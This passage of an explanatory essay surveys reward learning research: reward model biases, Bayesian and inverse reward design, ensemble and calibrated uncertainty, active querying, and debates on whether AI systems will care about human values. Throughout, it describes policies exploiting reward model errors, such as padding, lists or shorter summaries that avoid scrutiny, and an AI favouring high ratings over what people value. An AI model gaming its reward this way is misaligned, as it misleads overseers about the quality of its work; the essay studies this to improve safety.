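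Some of this may be accurate learning rather than bad extrapolation. If the people who labelled the training data liked confident and agreeable answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly has learned its data well. This would illustrate Yudkowsky's point that the best predictor of people's ratings has to reproduce their errors. The new bias against long answers is different, since nobody wanted a model to score short wrong answers above long right ones. A correction that worked on the curated data had the wrong effect on other answers.

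The tests also stay close to familiar cases, such as a padded answer to a school mathematics problem. If reward models misjudge these, it is hard to be confident about their scores for outcomes no one has seen. But the length bias did little harm when Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. Removing the length direction raised accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. They did not train language models on these rewards, so their results don't show how far a policy would exploit the remaining biases.

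### Is the reward model or the policy at fault?

When an agent behaves badly, its reward model may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to maximise a correct one. Tien and colleagues distinguished these cases by checking which policy scored higher on the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning robot scored 45.0 on the learned reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. On the true reward, the spinning robot scored −42.7 and the other policy scored −5.6. The error was therefore in the reward model, since training had found behaviour that scored highly on it. If the good policy had scored higher on the learned reward, the error would have been in the training.

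Policies can fail even with a perfect reward function. Leike and colleagues call this the *reward-result gap* and list several causes, such as rewards too rare for the agent to find or training that stops improving too soon. Distribution shift can also cause it. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run right even though their training reward was correct, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses *reward confusion* for the corresponding mistake in a reward model. In CoinRun, a reward model with this flaw would score running right more highly than getting the coin.

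The right remedy depends on whether the policy or the reward model is at fault. Retraining can sometimes fix a policy when the reward function is sound, but if the reward model itself rewards running to the right, more training would only make the agent do so more reliably.

When a reward model is trained on human labels, a low game score may not mean it failed. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models led to lower scores in Montezuma's Revenge when people supplied the comparisons, partly because people penalised the character's death and the game's score did not. An agent that avoids dying may be doing what its trainers wanted, even if it earns fewer points. But human labels also caused real errors in the same experiment. People tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, and some agents got stuck repeating fruitless moves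 because the reward model had learned from these labels to score them highly.

### Planners exploit world models too

A planner will exploit errors in its world model as readily as errors in its reward model. If the household robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door, the planner may choose that route. The collision would then reveal the error, but only the owner can correct a wrong score from the reward model.

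Such corrections were scarce in the Atari experiments. The reward model received at most 6,800 labels over 50 million steps of play, or about one for every 7,400 steps. A world model trained on the same play could have checked a prediction at every step. The labels were still enough to close the loopholes, but these were games where a clip took less than two seconds to watch and losing did no damage. If a result takes years to judge, or the first visit to a state the reward model overrates does permanent harm, the correction may come too late.

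## Can a learner that tracks its own uncertainty act safely in new states?

If a correction might come too late, a learner has to recognise in advance that its reward function could be wrong. A common proposal is to keep many reward functions that fit the evidence, instead of only the best one. Before acting, the learner scores each plan with all of them and measures how much the scores differ. If they differ a lot, it either picks a plan that looks acceptable under all of them or asks a person. This could stop the learner from relying on bad extrapolations, although it wouldn't make utilities extrapolate better.

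### Keeping every reward function that fits

*Bayesian IRL*, the method that gave the odds on the rug penalty earlier, is the standard way to keep many reward functions. Suppose a reward function gives a weight to each feature of a route, such as steps taken, rug squares crossed and scorpions met. If φ(ξ) lists how often each feature occurs on route ξ, and w lists the weights, the route's total reward is w·φ(ξ), meaning each count times its weight, added up. After seeing the owner take routes ξ₁ to ξₙ, the learner gives each w this probability:

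P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · [exp(β w·φ(ξ₁)) / Z(w)] · … · [exp(β w·φ(ξₙ)) / Z(w)]

P(w) is the probability the learner gave w at the start, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(ξ)) over every route the owner could have taken. The result is the *posterior*.

Suppose the rug penalty in the robot's room is either 0 or 4, the scorpion penalty is either 0 or 1,000, and all four combinations start out equally likely. The owner then takes the detour twice, and no scorpion appears.

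| Rug penalty | Scorpion penalty | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 25% | 49.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 25% | 0.9% |

The robot is now almost sure about the rug but still as unsure about scorpions as before. If it kept only one reward function, it would have to pick a scorpion penalty arbitrarily, and it could not then distinguish this guess from its well-supported penalty for the rug.

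### A designer who forgot about lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on grass and dirt, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally has no reason to avoid lava when it encounters it.

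They propose that the robot should treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w for the weights she really wants, the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(w̃))

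Here φ(w̃) lists the average feature counts of the routes the robot would take in the training environment if it tried to maximise w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Because the training environment has no lava, every route there has a lava count of 0. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by 0 in both the exponential and Z(w), so its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot can infer from this that Alice leaving lava out of her reward function is not evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

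Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean working out how the robot would behave under every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. In one, they used only a random sample of those reward functions. In the other, they applied Bayesian IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward function produces in training.

### Planning for the worst case

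Having a posterior doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A robot that maximises its average reward will treat lava as worth 0 and drive across it whenever that shortens the route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. They calculated the worst case either as the lowest total for the whole route or as the sum of the lowest scores for each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One sampled reward function scores lava at −10 and ice at +2, while another scores lava at +2 and ice at −10. The whole-route worst case is −8, since both functions give that total. The step-by-step worst case is −20, although neither function rates both squares badly.

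The step-by-step version was substantially more reliable in the researchers' tests. They suggest this is because it needs only one sampled reward function that rates lava badly, whereas the whole-route version needs one that also captures the worst case for every other kind of terrain.

Both versions need a reference point. Suppose one reward function scores route X at 10 and route Y at 4, and another scores X at 1 and Y at 3. The worst cases are 1 for X and 3 for Y, so the robot chooses Y. Now add 20 to both of the second function's scores. Y still scores 2 points higher than X under that function, but the worst cases become 10 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot chooses X. To prevent this, designers have to choose a reference point and give it the same score under every reward function. If they choose the starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the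 average features of the training routes gave the best results, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The main experiment measured how often a simulated robot touched lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but Alice's reward function left it out. In another, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test maps one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as a target. A reward function that relied on either sensor would fit the training data, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In these simple versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, unlike a robot that took Alice's reward function literally.

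In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. Alice's reward function was a linear fit to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and targets. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because the posterior included reward functions that penalised the numbers describing lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier labels a lava square "target", a robot that is completely unsure about lava can still drive on to it.

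### Three reward models and three plans

Calculating a posterior over every possible setting of a large neural network is too expensive. Researchers often train an *ensemble* instead, which is a set of reward models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. They treat disagreement among the models as a sign of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from missing evidence. A common pessimistic score is

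mean − k × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores spread around their mean, and k sets how cautious the planner is. A planner can also use the lowest score in the ensemble.

Suppose a household assistant has three reward models and three plans for the night. Plan A leaves everything as usual. Plan B hands the heating over to a system the owner has never used. Plan C switches off the carbon monoxide alarm, which has been beeping.

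| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only A and B are available, B has the higher mean and A has the higher minimum. The standard deviation for B is 5.1, so A has the higher pessimistic score for any k above about 0.2. Choosing A over B gains 6 points if model 3 is right, but loses 6 if model 1 is right and 3 if model 2 is right.

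All three rules select plan C when it is available. The models learned from an owner who always preferred quiet nights, and the alarm never mattered in the data, so they all make the same mistake. Since they agree completely about C, no value of k lowers its score. Caution does lower the score of B, which makes C look better by comparison.

### What ensembles did for language models

Two studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about how often plans like C cause trouble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) copied the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human judges often disagree with one another. They then picked the best of up to 12,500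 answers by the ensemble's mean score, by its minimum score, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance of the scores.

Answers chosen by the two cautious rules never got worse as the search widened. Answers chosen by the mean didn't get worse with clean labels either, but eventually did with noisy ones. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Four or five models were usually enough.

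When Coste and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and a penalty that large considerably reduced the quality of the answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels, and they examined what the models in an ensemble have in common. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models on a large body of general text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size.

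The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size, accuracy on comparisons of summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. They disagreed even more about answers from a language model trained with one of them as its reward. A test on familiar data would have missed most of the uncertainty.

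The researchers judged the ensembles with a larger reward model trained on the same human data. It scored summaries chosen by a single reward model above the original language model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 90 per cent for ensembles whose members didn't. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as the cautious rules.

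The models in an ensemble still shared mistakes. About 8 per cent of the answers in one set of human data contained lists, and people preferred those answers no more often than others. After training on an ensemble, the language model used lists in about half its answers. In another task, its summaries doubled in length. After training for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so there was less it could get wrong. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, just as all three models scored plan C highly.

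Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions near the training data but underestimate it far away, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the thermostat example, suppose every model in an ensemble assumes that discomfort grows linearly on either side of 21 °C, and noise in the data makes the slopes vary between 0.95 and 1.05. At 45 °C, the models predict utilities from −22.8 to −25.2. If the owner's true utility is −192, the error is about 70 times the spread of those predictions.

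The difference between the studies probably comes partly from the gold model. Coste and colleagues' reward models only had to match another network, whereas human comparisons may reflect reasons that no network in the ensemble has learned. Researchers have since found ways to build ensembles with less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared language model with a separate final layer for each member, and recommends the minimum score, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found inferior. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. However, members that share most of a network seem likely to share more of its mistakes.

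### Uncertainty estimates in 2026

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives an 80 per cent chance that people will prefer the first of two answers, they prefer it about 80 per cent of the time.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks that share a language model. The second trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's layers. The third switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its scores change. The fourth calculates an approximate posterior for only the final layer. The researchers trained each kind of model on three sets of comparisons, containing about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on a separate benchmark.

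No method was best in every case. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that left the language model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was mostly below 10 percentage points. The models gave upper and lower limits for each probability, and the average distance by which actual frequencies fell outside these limits was usually less than 4 points. One ensemble's limits became much less reliable at the largest model size.

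These results are encouraging for a change of dataset, but *RewardUQ* excludes the reinforcement learning that would push answers towards the reward model's mistakes. A reward model's calibration depends partly on which answers it judges. If it gives 80 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 comparisons and gets 800 right, it is calibrated on those comparisons. If a language model then learns to produce only answers like those in the other 200, the reward model will be wrong nearly every time, with the same 80 per cent confidence.

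In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model that predicts a range for each answer's rating instead of a single number. They adjust the ranges with *conformal prediction*, which uses rated answers held back from training. With 999 such answers, for example, they would widen the ranges until at least 900 contained the true rating. This mathematically guarantees that the range for a new answer has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing its true rating, provided the new answer comes from the same source as the 999.

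That condition fails when a planner searches for high scores. Even if the answers come from the same source, the guarantee holds only on average across them. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 true ratings may fall outside their ranges, perhaps 50 of them below. A planner that picks the answer whose range has the highest lower limit will tend to pick one of those 50, because their ranges are too high.

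Pan and colleagues use the width of the range during reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their illustration, the average is 9, a padded answer wrongly scores 20 and a good answer scores 8, so ordinary training would encourage the padded answer and discourage the good one. Their method multiplies each answer's influence by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance in true quality within the group and N is the uncertainty about that answer. If S is 4, an answer with N = 1 keeps 80 per cent of its influence and one with N = 36 keeps 10 per cent, so a padded answer with a highly uncertain score would have little effect. But the method still compares answers with the ordinary average of 9, so training would still discourage the good answer.

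Pan and colleagues tested only the reward model. On each of three datasets, they took the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty under each method and measured how well that method predicted the answers' ratings. Their method reached R² values of 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best competing methods. Picking half the answers at random gave 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850, so the uncertainty estimates do help identify reliable scores. However, the test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, and the paper reports no reinforcement learning runs to support its claim of reduced reward hacking. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make the method less reliable.

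### Asking before acting

A learner can ask a person about a plan it is unsure of instead of avoiding the plan. Suppose the assistant can choose only A or B, considers its three reward models equally likely to be right, and can ask the owner one question that reveals B's true value. If the answer is 12 or 9, it will choose B. If the answer is 0, it will choose A for 6 points. On average it will get (12 + 9 + 6)/3 = 9 points, compared with 7 if it chooses B without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if the owner's time and annoyance amount to less than 2 points.

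*Active reward learning* uses this idea to decide which labels to collect, usually by asking about the cases where the learner is most uncertain. These labels should teach it more than labels for random cases. This has not always worked with language models. Eisenstein and colleagues mention negative results by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who suspected that their ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

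Asking about disagreement also misses plan C. All three models give it 10 points, so the assistant expects to learn nothing by asking about it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method, ReQueST, that asks about more than disagreement. It generates imagined behaviour for a person to judge, and chooses what to generate in four ways:

- **Highest uncertainty.** The assistant would ask about plan B.
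- **Highest predicted reward.** It would ask about plan C and could discover the shared mistake before acting on it.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** It could find out how people feel about an accident at a chemical plant without causing one.
- **Greatest novelty.** It could ask about a scorpion even if every reward model gave the scorpion the same score.

In the experiments, the resulting reward models still worked when agents started from new states, the kind of shift under which the demonstration learners failed in the InitShift test. Final performance was at least twice that of methods adapted from earlier work.

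The world model again has to simulate the states the learner asks about, and the owner has to understand what the question shows. A picture of the bedroom after plan C would look normal, because carbon monoxide is invisible. The assistant would have to mention the gas, and a learner whose reward models all ignore the alarm might not treat the gas as relevant.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method won't work well unless its set of reward functions includes a good approximation to the true one. They give the example of a robot that receives only the colour of each square and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the colour values.

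Suppose the robot measures only redness, and that dirt has a redness of 0.5, lava 0.9 and the target 1.0. If reward must be a straight-line function of redness, and dirt is worth 0 and the target 10, then lava must be worth 8. No other line fits the dirt and the target, so even the most cautious planner will cross the lava. The reward model is misspecified, like the false models of human choice discussed earlier.

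Adding hypotheses helps, but it also makes more things look dangerous. If the robot allows a separate value for every shade of red, a new shade could have any value. The robot will then avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold.

A learner can also check whether people's answers are unlikely under all its hypotheses. If Alice says that lava is worth −100 when every hypothesis predicts about 8, the robot should conclude that all of them are wrong, instead of choosing the closest one. This check works only if the robot asks about lava, and it has no particular reason to ask when its hypotheses agree on lava's value.

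Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that become less certain as a situation moves away from the training data. The approximate posterior in *RewardUQ* does this to some extent. With a single feature, the uncertainty is z/√H, where z is the feature's size and H is the sum of the squared differences in that feature across the training comparisons, plus a small constant. If the feature differed by 1 in each of 10,000 comparisons, its uncertainty is about 0.01 per unit. If it never differed and the constant is 0.01, the uncertainty is 10 per unit.

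But the network that produces the features may represent an entirely new situation with familiar ones, as the classifier did when it labelled lava as a target. The calculated uncertainty would then be too small. Ensembles of world models can be overconfident in the same way, although observation is more likely to correct them.

### The cost of caution

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, caution usually didn't make the language model's answers worse, and often made them better. But the model could always give familiar answers, and caution is harder when every option is new.

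Suppose a river floods the owner's street for the first time. The assistant could move the furniture upstairs, let water into the cellar to relieve the pressure on the walls, or do nothing. It has never seen the results of any of these, and for each one at least one reward function predicts −1,000, so the minimum score doesn't favor any of them. If the designers instead fixed the score of "do nothing" at 0 as the reference point, the assistant will do nothing while the water rises. Doing nothing was a sensible default on an ordinary day, but during a flood it also leads to a new state.

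A milder rule, such as a small k, would let the assistant act. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of penalties worked well, but they could check this against the gold model. In a flood, nobody can tell which k is right until afterwards. The assistant could be more cautious about actions it can't undo, moving the furniture without hesitation but asking before it floods the cellar. To do this, it must predict which actions it can undo, which is partly a question of physics, and know which losses the owner would consider permanent.

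Asking takes time too, and the owner may not know the answer. The assistant can't wait until it has learned every value that might matter, because there could always be another nobody has mentioned.

### When people have no settled answer

More evidence normally reduces epistemic uncertainty, but this assumes there is an answer to find. *RewardUQ*, like most work on the subject, assumes that people's comparisons come from one fixed reward function and treats any remaining inconsistency as noise.

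Suppose the assistant repeatedly asks the owner about the drug that makes every temperature feel pleasant. The owner accepts it whenever the question mentions painkillers and refuses it whenever the question mentions burns. After 500 questions of each kind, the owner has accepted the drug half the time. A learner using the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that taking and refusing the drug are equally good, with a 95 per cent margin of error of only about 0.12 points. It would be almost certain that the owner is indifferent, although the owner had a definite opinion every time.

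A better learner would estimate a separate utility for each wording and notice that the two differ greatly. It could then treat the matter as unsettled, withhold the drug by default, and let the owner decide. But it would still have to choose how to word the question.

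## Can knowledge about people fill the gaps that behaviour leaves?

A cautious learner can avoid or ask about scorpions, but it still doesn't know how much its owner would mind one. Most people could answer immediately, without having seen the owner near a scorpion. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He reasons that the cousin values health, which a scorpion would threaten. A learner that could reason like this would have evidence about many states for which it has no behaviour to learn from.

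### From one value to another

De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. People want many things for the sake of other things, he argues, so a learner can work out unknown values from known ones. He proposes this formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is how much a person values outcome o, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that o makes more or less likely. Each Impact is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the same quantity if o doesn't happen:

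Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. They have to describe causes, not just correlations. For example, if frail people get vaccinated more often, flu might be more common among the vaccinated even though the vaccine works.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and the sore arm from the injection is worth −1. In an ordinary winter, she thinks her risk of flu is 10 per cent without the vaccine and 4 per cent with it. The Impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6, and being vaccinated is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The same three values also cover winters she has never experienced:

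| Situation | Risk without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Impact | Value of being vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winter | 10% | 4% | 6 | 5 |
| Miriam is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| New strain that the vaccine doesn't stop | 10% | 10% | 0 | −1 |
| Pandemic | 50% | 20% | 30 | 29 |

A learner that had seen only ordinary winters might conclude that Miriam likes being vaccinated, and assign vaccination 5 points in every row. The learner that inferred the family liked having a full fuel tank made the same mistake. De Font-Reaulx blames representing values as a utility function, which can record how much Miriam values the vaccine but not that she values it because of the flu. His criticism doesn't apply to every form of IRL. A learner that attaches the reward to flu instead of vaccination, and plans with a world model, will calculate the vaccine's value correctly. He agrees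 that reinforcement learning has the tools for this.

We can also reason backwards, from Miriam's choices to her utilities. If she accepts a sore arm to lower her risk of flu by 6 percentage points, and she is choosing sensibly, flu must be at least 1/0.06, or about 17, times as bad for her as a sore arm. A new pill that lowered her risk by 20 percentage points should then be worth at least 3.3 times as much to her as avoiding a sore arm, ignoring side effects, even though she has never heard of the pill.

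The scorpion gets a value in the same way. If the owner values a sting at −500 and thinks a scorpion in the bedroom has a 20 per cent chance of stinging, the scorpion is worth −100. De Font-Reaulx applies this reasoning to unprecedented catastrophes, which people would hate for destroying so much that they already value. Where he is right, the claim that U extrapolates worse than P is much weaker, because the learner needs to know only that the owner dislikes being stung, and the rest depends on facts about scorpions.

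### Basic values and false beliefs

The formula moves the problem to r(o), which represents what people value for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx says the brain has some capacity to evaluate experiences as good or bad, but he considers it empirically implausible that these evaluations reduce to pleasure and pain. He doesn't offer another account of them.

For many new states, r(o) is the uncertain part. A learner could use values it already knows to calculate how the drug that makes every temperature feel pleasant would affect burns and heating bills. But whether it is good to feel comfortable in a freezing room depends on r, and the owner's past behaviour may contain no evidence about that. A catastrophe is easier to evaluate because it damages nearly everything people care about. A future that improved some of those things and removed others would be much harder.

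De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man gets 5 points of pleasure from smoking, values serious illness at −200, and thinks smoking raises his risk of it by 1 percentage point. Smoking is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 to him. If it really raises the risk by 15 percentage points, its value is 5 − 30 = −25. The designers have to decide whether the AI should use the risk he believes or the real one when it chooses whether to buy him cigarettes.

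The smoker's false belief can also mislead the learner about his basic values. If the learner assumes that he knows the true risk, it will infer from his smoking that serious illness costs him at most 5/0.15, or about 33 points. It might then recommend a job that is worth 4 extra points to him but raises his risk of illness by 10 percentage points, because it puts the cost of that added risk at no more than 3.3 points when the actual cost is 20. Inference from value to value can therefore spread a mistake about one belief to outcomes unrelated to smoking.

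### A robot that infers what the demonstrations were for

De Font-Reaulx's paper is a philosophical proposal with no experiment. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tested a related idea on robot arms. If somebody shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes that doesn't extend to modelling clay. The method in *GIFT* first infers why the person packed the paintbrush.

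A language model, GPT-4o, receives descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of default movements in the same scenes, and proposes a purpose that would explain the difference, such as packing art supplies. When new objects appear, GPT-4o matches each one to a training object that serves the same purpose, such as clay to a paintbrush, or labels it a "distractor" if nothing fits. The robot then scores its plans with the original reward function, unchanged, treating the clay as a paintbrush.

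The researchers compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects. One matched them by image similarity, another by the similarity of their written descriptions, and a third asked GPT-4o to match them without telling it the purpose. The researchers measured how often each method picked the trajectory that the person would prefer from a pair, using four tasks and a pool of more than 50 objects. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent when the robot packed a backpack or put things in a drawer, and by 7 per cent in two simpler tasks, moving a mug safely past electronics and sweeping paper away from a spill.

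The errors show why knowing the purpose helped. In appearance and wording, a toothbrush and a broomstick resemble a paintbrush more than clay does, and a paper ring resembles a diamond ring more than a laptop does. Even with the best similarity threshold, chosen using the test answers, the image and text methods only traded one kind of error for another. When GPT-4o was not told the purpose, it often classed relevant objects as distractors. On a physical robot, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and putting a phone away with the valuables.

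This is good evidence that knowledge about people can extend a reward function to objects the robot has never seen. But GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about clay and art classes, so the objects were new only to the robot. The researchers also supplied part of the right level of abstraction by telling GPT-4o to describe purposes in terms of categories instead of particular objects. In the simulations, they generated the preferred trajectories from a reward function they had written.

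GIFT's matching step can only give a new object the role of an old one or treat it as irrelevant, so a scorpion next to the art supplies would probably get the same label as a spoon. Amin and colleagues prove that if similar states have similar rewards, matching can change a plan's score by only a limited amount. But their bound measures the change from the learned reward function's own score for the new state, which may already be wrong. They also acknowledge that GIFT doesn't yet detect when a match is too uncertain to make.

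### Is judging outcomes the easy part?

GIFT relies on a language model's knowledge of what people care about. Beren Millidge thinks such knowledge is so easy to acquire that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of Soares's prediction. People discuss their values constantly, so a network trained on their writing learns those values along with everything else. He points out that developers can make a useful reward model by adding one small layer to a language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what the layer needs.

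He also argues that judging is easier than producing. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors takes a search. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes summarises this side of the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and gives his own example. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is certainly against making one. An AI could learn that preference from him and still apply it once it could make the plague itself.

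The size of the added layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers usually adjust the rest of the network too. The arithmetic analogy also assumes a rule that settles which answers are correct, and ethical judgement has no such rule. Reward models built this way still preferred a user's wrong answer in a large share of the tests by Fein and colleagues. Millidge himself accepts that a policy may find a reward model's errors if developers optimise directly against the model without restraint.

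His comparison also differs from the one between U and P. He uses "capabilities" to mean the ability to bring outcomes about, which takes planning and skill as well as prediction. Recognising a good outcome could therefore be easier than achieving one, even if a learner's utility function extrapolated worse than its physics. Judging a plan also requires predicting what it will do. Byrnes can reject the super-plague at once because the result is clear from its name, but he would need much longer to judge a proposal for reorganising a country's hospitals.

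### How well do language models predict human judgements?

If human writing contains enough information about values, language models should be able to predict people's judgements about cases the writing doesn't cover. Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a word or two so that the meaning was very different. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". People's ratings changed much more than those of the models, even Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments.

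The models seem to have rated the new scenario by its resemblance to the old one, much as the video networks imitated the nearest training clip. This is evidence against the claim that learning from text is enough to extrapolate judgements reliably. But the scenarios were short and the changes were designed to be difficult, and newer models may well distinguish words such as "shaming" and "shaving".

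*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Giuseppe Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts with those of many people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced the spread of human verdicts well when people largely agreed, but much less well when opinion was divided. They also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. An assistant that relied on such a model would therefore be most trustworthy on dilemmas where people largely agree, which are the ones where its owner hardly needs advice.

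Both studies bear on whether a model can represent human judgements, but neither could test this on states nobody has considered, because there would be no human judgements to compare with the predictions. Researchers could get closer to such a test by training a model only on text from before some invention, describing the invention to it, and comparing its predictions with what people later thought. For example, they could ask a model trained on text from before 1978 to predict how people would come to regard in vitro fertilisation. But the later opinions would partly reflect decades of argument and experience, so the researchers would have to decide which year's opinion to treat as the right answer.

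### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An accurate model of human values would be useful only if the AI's decisions depended on it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) separates three things that people often confuse. An AI may understand what people value, it may provide a function that reports the value of an outcome when somebody asks, and it may care about those values, in the sense that they determine what it does. Providing the function requires more than understanding, because an AI that understands what people value could still lie about it or stay silent.

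Barnett argues that researchers at MIRI used to expect difficulty with the second as well as the third. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the objective Mickey gave it leaves out things he cares about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant, and gave sensible answers when they asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use a language model as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

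Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. He said the complexity of value mattered because somebody had to get it all into the AI's preferences, and putting it into the AI's predictions doesn't achieve that. Soares added that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is different from identifying what would still be good after an extremely powerful search had optimised it. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, conceding that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early.

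Barnett's argument is strongest for a system that asks a language model to evaluate each outcome and then acts on the answers, because its designers have made its decisions depend on what the model knows about people. But a planner searching for high scores would favour outcomes that the language model wrongly rates highly, as it would with any other learned reward function. Human-level judgement may be good enough to evaluate the plans people normally propose, but not the strangest plan out of a million.

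If training has to produce the right motivation by itself, better understanding needn't lead to better motives. A better world model makes human values easier to specify, since it already contains the relevant concepts, but it makes other goals easier to specify too. Suppose that, given the world model, a goal of doing what people value takes 40 bits to describe and a goal of getting high ratings takes 30. If training favours simple goals, halving a goal's probability for every extra bit, the ratings goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. An improved world model that shortens both descriptions by 10 bits leaves this ratio unchanged. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure such descriptions in a real network.

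### How values spread from narrow training

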